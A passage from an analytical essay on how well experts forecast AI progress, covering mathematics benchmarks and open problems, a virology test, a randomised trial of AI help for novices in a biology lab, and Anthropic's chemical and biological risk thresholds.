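Williams and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to real conversations, by oversampling those most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling. Without oversampling, replaying a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Even with oversampling, old conversations may not reveal failures that only a new model's tools make possible.

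## Expert forecasts of AI in mathematics

Most of the forecasts described so far extend a curve or start from tests of an existing model. People also forecast AI progress by judgement, and the longest scored record of such forecasts is in mathematics, where most were too low. The record runs from school competition problems in 2021 to November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

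### Competition problems

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. One of them was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had built. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how high the 2025 forecast was.

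On the day the first forecast closed, Google published a score of 50.3%. If Google had published a day later, the record at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high. Instead, the score nearly reached the forecast for 2025 three years early. A second group of forecasters, whom Steinhardt paid to predict the 2026 score, had given only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3%.

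Forecasts made just after this jump were much more accurate. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023. The result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had slightly overestimated progress.

In a larger tournament in 2022, AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments) forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast was 2030 among the experts and 2035 among the superforecasters. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

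### FrontierMath

Mathematicians wrote the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark specially for it, and a specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. The best score was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened in late 2024, and the survey listed it as 24% after OpenAI announced o3. The respondents' median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. According to Epoch AI, 76.5% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, so their stated uncertainty was also about right.

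Forecasts for later years were far too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, which regularly surveys 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. When the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030 and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more.

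Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Forecast | Date it was for | Predicted score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Todd | End of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP, median member of the public | End of 2030 | 50% | 87% by June 2026 |
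| LEAP, median expert | End of 2030 | 75% | 87% by June 2026 |
| Todd | 2030 | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |

The 2025 and 2026 scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the new version are higher across the board. It is also the source for the 87% score, which Claude Fable 5 achieved.

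If no model could solve the faulty problems, the highest possible score on the old version was about 58%, and a model that scored 40.7% had solved about 70% of the sound problems. The true effect is probably smaller, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a badly worded problem.

The faults may also have misled people about how much higher models could score. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It guessed that further runs of the same models would raise this share to less than 70%, and conservatively assumed that a tenth of the problems were faulty. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have had wrong answer keys. Even so, Epoch AI's published projection of 70% in the first half of 2026 was much closer to the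 outcome than the panel's forecasts were.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one of them. Forecasters therefore used these problems to ask when AI would do mathematics that the best human mathematicians could not.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a large survey of AI researchers that ran in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this rank. VentureBeat gives the previous year's answer as 27 years, or about 2050. If the two figures are comparable, researchers pushed their forecast about four years further into the future during a year when models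 were improving quickly.

Other forecasts were earlier, but still cautious. Among 17 forecasters on the website Metaculus (2024), the median forecast was December 2035 for an AI working independently, with publication in a peer-reviewed journal. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 its experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027.

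AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day.

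According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches, but says Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. Claude's contribution easily meets LEAP's standard of substantial help, but may not meet the Metaculus standard of an AI working independently.

LEAP's 2027 forecast will probably still score well, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians, so a solution published after 2025 can't count by the end of 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and LEAP team member, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he forecast 2% for 2027 because of this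 rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mainly because Google DeepMind's chief executive had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away.

The 2030 forecast may also be hard to judge. For the one problem solved earlier, the prize was awarded more than seven years after the proof was published, and a similar delay would put the awards for both 2026 proofs after 2030. A forecast of what AI can do is therefore better based on the date of the proof, with the prize forecast separately because it depends on an institution's decision.

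The rule explains only part of the panel's caution. It doesn't explain the results of the researcher survey, which asked when AI would be able to do such a task.

### Percentage points and a trend that might not last

Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. First, he thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20% when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. Second, he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one.

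The table gives a rough estimate of how much each mistake matters. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% in November 2024, and we can date LEAP's starting score of 19% to August 2025. The table extends a straight line through those two points, first in percentage points and then in log-odds, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.

| Date | Line in percentage points | Line in log-odds | Best score |
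|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 27% | 41% | 40.7% |
| June 2026 | 38% | 78% | 87% |
| September 2026 | 44% | 89% | 94% |

The log-odds line is much more accurate, although its near-perfect figure for December is luck. Dating the 19% to June instead of August would raise that figure to 66%, but the log-odds line would still be the closer of the two in 2026.

Extrapolating in percentage points doesn't by itself explain the panel's forecast for 2030, however, because even that line reaches 100% in early 2029. To expect 75% at the end of 2030, an expert had to believe that progress would slow to less than half its recent pace in percentage points, or about a seventh of its recent pace in log-odds.

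Combining Todd's two mistakes comes closer to the forecasts. Half the recent pace in percentage points gives 34% at the end of 2026, compared with Todd's prediction of 32%, and 79% at the end of 2030, compared with the median expert's 75%. The second match is sensitive to the choice of date, since using the June date would turn 79% into 99%, and few experts will have made this exact calculation. But doubt about the trend would have caused a much smaller error on the right scale, log-odds, where half the recent pace still gives 67% at the end of 2026.

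The doubt was reasonable in 2025 because nearly all of the rise from 2% to 19% came with a single model, o3, which was weak evidence of a trend. Trusting the jump too much was also a mistake. In May 2025, an Epoch AI researcher expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% a reasonable forecast because about three-quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. The researcher later concluded that these levels are a poor guide to which problems a model can solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

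### Known answers and open problems

Many forecasters also believed that solving test problems, even very hard ones, was fundamentally different from solving open problems. In LEAP's summary of the panel's reasons, one mathematician points out that the Olympiad gives gifted school students an afternoon to solve problems with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Others thought such problems needed new concepts and that language models could only recombine old ones. Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing genuinely new ideas.

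The evidence available in 2025 supported the experts' forecasts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a trial of Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. One mathematician involved thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

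Experts had little warning even shortly before the Riemann hypothesis was proved. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove it and failed. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Anthropic reported that Claude raised this bound to 67.2% during the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. That may have been correct, since a better bound need not lead to a proof, but the failed attempt deserved more weight than it got as evidence of what the model could do.

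In October, OpenAI proved a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had not expected to see even that proved in his lifetime, and he called the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking, according to Hindustan Times.

Famous successes are a biased sample, because nobody reports on the open problems that AI tries and fails to solve. A better test fixes the list of problems in advance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 conjectures posed or studied by Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, picked the ones that looked hardest and most interesting. Each had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, many through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Bloom estimates that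 AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

Open problems were harder for models, as the sceptics had said. The success rate on them was 25% (17 of 68), while the best FrontierMath score was already 94%. But the sceptics were wrong to think that skill at FrontierMath problems would not carry over to open ones. The gap looks like a difference in difficulty, which models can overcome by improving, and a forecaster could have treated it as a delay of perhaps a year or two instead of thirty.

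### Why the forecast for the end of 2025 was so close

The AI Digest forecast was accurate partly by luck. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above it. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall median. The 24% starting score was OpenAI's own figure, while the best score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%. The higher starting score pushed forecasts up, while the faulty problems kept the final score down.

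A short horizon also helps, because an error in the assumed pace has less time to grow. In the log-odds calculation above, halving the pace lowers the forecast by 12 points after four months and by 31 points after thirteen months. But the 2021 forecast for MATH was also made less than a year ahead, and it was off by nearly 38 points.

The accurate forecasts had their timing in common. Steinhardt's forecast for 2023 came just after Google's jump on MATH, and many of the AI Digest respondents had just seen o3. In both cases, forecasters already knew the method that would produce most of the next year's gains and only had to judge how large those gains would be. The 2021 forecasters had to allow for a method that nobody had yet shown to work on MATH. Two successes are a small sample, and the LEAP experts' forecasts were too low even though they also knew about reasoning models. Knowing the method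 probably helps for about a year, after which further improvements start to matter.

### What mathematics shows about other fields

Programming is the closest comparison to mathematics, since a computer can also check the answer. Todd forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% by the end of 2025. According to Todd, his forecast was well above the average among experts, superforecasters and the public, so the typical forecast was even further below the actual score.

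Other forecasts from the same people were more accurate or overestimated progress. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than expected on recognising images altered to fool the model. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Most forecasters expected 4% of work tasks to be done with AI at the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, a much smaller error than on FrontierMath.

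In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to estimate the dates of advances in eight scientific fields. Every model's average date was too late, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 36 months for GPT-4o. This is limited evidence that forecasts are too late throughout science, because all of these advances had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who allows for delays and failures will look too slow on a list that leaves out the failures. AI models also may not make the same mistakes as human forecasters.

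How quickly people can check results in another field is a better guide to what to expect from AI there. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical problems because a program marks the answers, and Lean let specialists confirm the Riemann proof in a day. LEAP's experts pointed out that a new drug typically takes more than ten years to get through the US approval process. If a model became as good at designing drugs as Claude is at mathematics, its drugs would still have to go through trials, so forecasts of approved drugs could be right even if forecasts of the model's ability were badly wrong.

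## Biology forecasts, test scores and a laboratory trial

Researchers can mark an AI model's written answers about biology in minutes, but they need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether those answers help anyone do an experiment. When they did both in 2025, models did much better on a written virology test than experts had forecast, but helped beginners in the laboratory less than experts had forecast.

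### The virology test

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated when AI would reach 13 possible capabilities and how each would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

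One of the abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 279 questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't require interpreting an image. A model can therefore beat a typical expert with a score that would be low on most benchmarks. The Institute's standard was stricter because it required matching the best team.

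Most participants expected AI to reach that standard after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than the typical forecast.

The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026. That condition came true, so by the experts' figures the risk should now be five times as high. But when the Institute asked 77 other people a very similar question later in 2025, their median estimate was again 0.3%.

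The second group may not have known about o3's result. Conditional forecasts also call for caution more generally. A forecaster who expects no model to pass a test until after 2030 would take a hypothetical early pass as a sign that AI is advancing quickly at everything, including practical help. If a model then does pass the test early, the forecaster may instead decide that the test was easier or less relevant than it seemed.

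### OpenAI's risk level

Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" by the end of 2025. OpenAI did so. Under its 2023 framework, a model qualified as "high" if it could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it could give anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a threat.

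Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and found that many had doubted the first route, and it thinks they were right to doubt it. They had also not expected models to give beginners enough help, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 does.

A single event forecast at 30% is weak evidence about the forecasters' accuracy, since such events should happen three times in ten. The survey also included forecasts for two other OpenAI risk levels whose outcomes could be checked, cybersecurity (60%) and model autonomy (65%), and both also rose. Three rises against an expected 1.55 suggest that the forecasts were somewhat too low, but all three depended on one company's decisions about the same models.

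Epoch AI linked the biology result to an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters "drastically" underestimated *uplift*, the extra success people get from using AI. If Epoch AI meant the Institute's study, that description is too strong. The study compared forecasts with a test score, and OpenAI's risk level is a company's judgement. Neither measures uplift, which requires comparing how well people do the work with and without AI.

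### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practice in the relevant laboratory skills. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They turned off the models' filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

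Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They got a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

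| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, participants who met the attendance rule | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The difference in the first row was not significant. In the second row, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large 5.9% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%. The third row's figure is 2.5%, below that limit, but it is one of about ten comparisons, so it is weak evidence by itself. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than people without it.

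### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial gave a very imprecise estimate of AI's effect on the main outcome. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% compared with 6.6%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

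Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's *power*, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the share of participants who succeeded from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, that chance would have been 73%.

The result rules out very large effects. The researchers had planned for 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Even if the true rate had been only 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

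Counting only people who complete all three tasks adds to the difficulty and has the same drawback as exact-match scoring. If beginners have a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, about 6% will complete all three. Raising each chance to 50% roughly doubles that figure to 13%, but both figures are so low that a trial of this size would probably miss the difference.

Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. These comparisons largely repeat one another, because anyone who reaches a late step has completed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be. Under a statistical model that allows for this overlap, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

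After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). I think a modest benefit is the best reading of these results, though there may be no benefit.

### Forecasts of the trial

The Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome before anyone knew it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts. The last column of this table is one median divided by the other.

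| Forecaster | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' forecasts were closest to both success rates, and the virologists' were furthest. But the virologists expected AI to make the smallest proportional difference, and their ratio of 1.3 is almost the same as the pooled analysis's estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. They seem to have overestimated beginners much more than AI. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain.

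The two surveys therefore found errors in opposite directions. A forecaster who concluded from the VCT result that people underestimate AI in biology, and raised every forecast to compensate, would have predicted the trial's result less accurately.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the result. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That is slow growth given how quickly models have improved on almost every written test, and only another trial can show whether the forecast is right.

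### Why the test and the trial disagree

The usual explanation is that a written test measures knowledge, while laboratory work also requires manual skill and trained observation. Participants' opinions support this, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do a procedure, as more helpful than any single AI model.

The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. It was also the task where AI seemed to help most. Models were less useful for assembling DNA, where much of the trouble was in planning. Because they often gave wrong information about what to use, people with AI were no more likely to request the right materials, although they made their requests sooner. Part of the gap therefore came from mistakes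 in the models' written answers, and a good VCT score did not guarantee correct answers to this kind of problem.

Poor elicitation by beginners could explain more of it. The VCT gives a model a full description of the problem, written by an expert in technical language. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the reply makes sense. About 62% of VCT questions include an image, but 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded one. Participants with AI used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million over the eight weeks.

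If elicitation were the main obstacle, we might expect heavier users to do better. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between use and success at growing cells. But the interval was again wide, from somewhat lower odds of success to 2.7 times higher, and people who are stuck may ask more questions. A trial that gave some participants much more training would be a better test.

GPT-5 was available only for the last 12 of the study's 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five, so most of the work relied on older models. The result is therefore a poor guide to what GPT-5 could do. The reliance on older models can't explain the disagreement with the VCT, however, because participants had o3, which had matched the top virologists, from the first day.

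The trial was also easier than real misuse in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to carry out a whole project. But a determined group could have advantages that the participants lacked, since it could take longer than eight weeks, work together and build better tools around the models. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

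### Anthropic's two thresholds

Companies have to make decisions about newer models without waiting for trials like this. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose shortage now limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI's 2023 definition of "high" put similar abilities under one label.

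| Model | Date in 2026 | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | – | Not reached |

Anthropic had already called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5, an earlier model, much less clear than before. Later decisions may not follow exactly the same standard, because Anthropic had updated its threshold for new weapons by August, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic based its decision on Opus 5.5 partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept it below CB-2.

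MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the decision depended heavily on exercises with human participants. These exercises are closer to real use than a question set is, but they involve few people and are slow, while Anthropic released the three models in the table within ten weeks.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from the exercises in which teams of experts worked on research problems with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and computational analysis, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

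Time saved had nearly doubled in seven weeks, while feasibility remained low. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not reached CB-2, but asks what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, leading to a sudden jump in capability that the present method may not catch in advance.

The doubt is reasonable if poor judgement limits the models. Even rapid improvement in literature reviews would then do little to make a plan more feasible until a new model or scaffold supplied the missing judgement, and nobody could predict from the earlier scores when that would happen.

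Anthropic added protection without waiting for CB-2, which gives it some safety margin. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A late warning would therefore matter most for Mythos, where Anthropic relies more on vetting users than on blocking requests.
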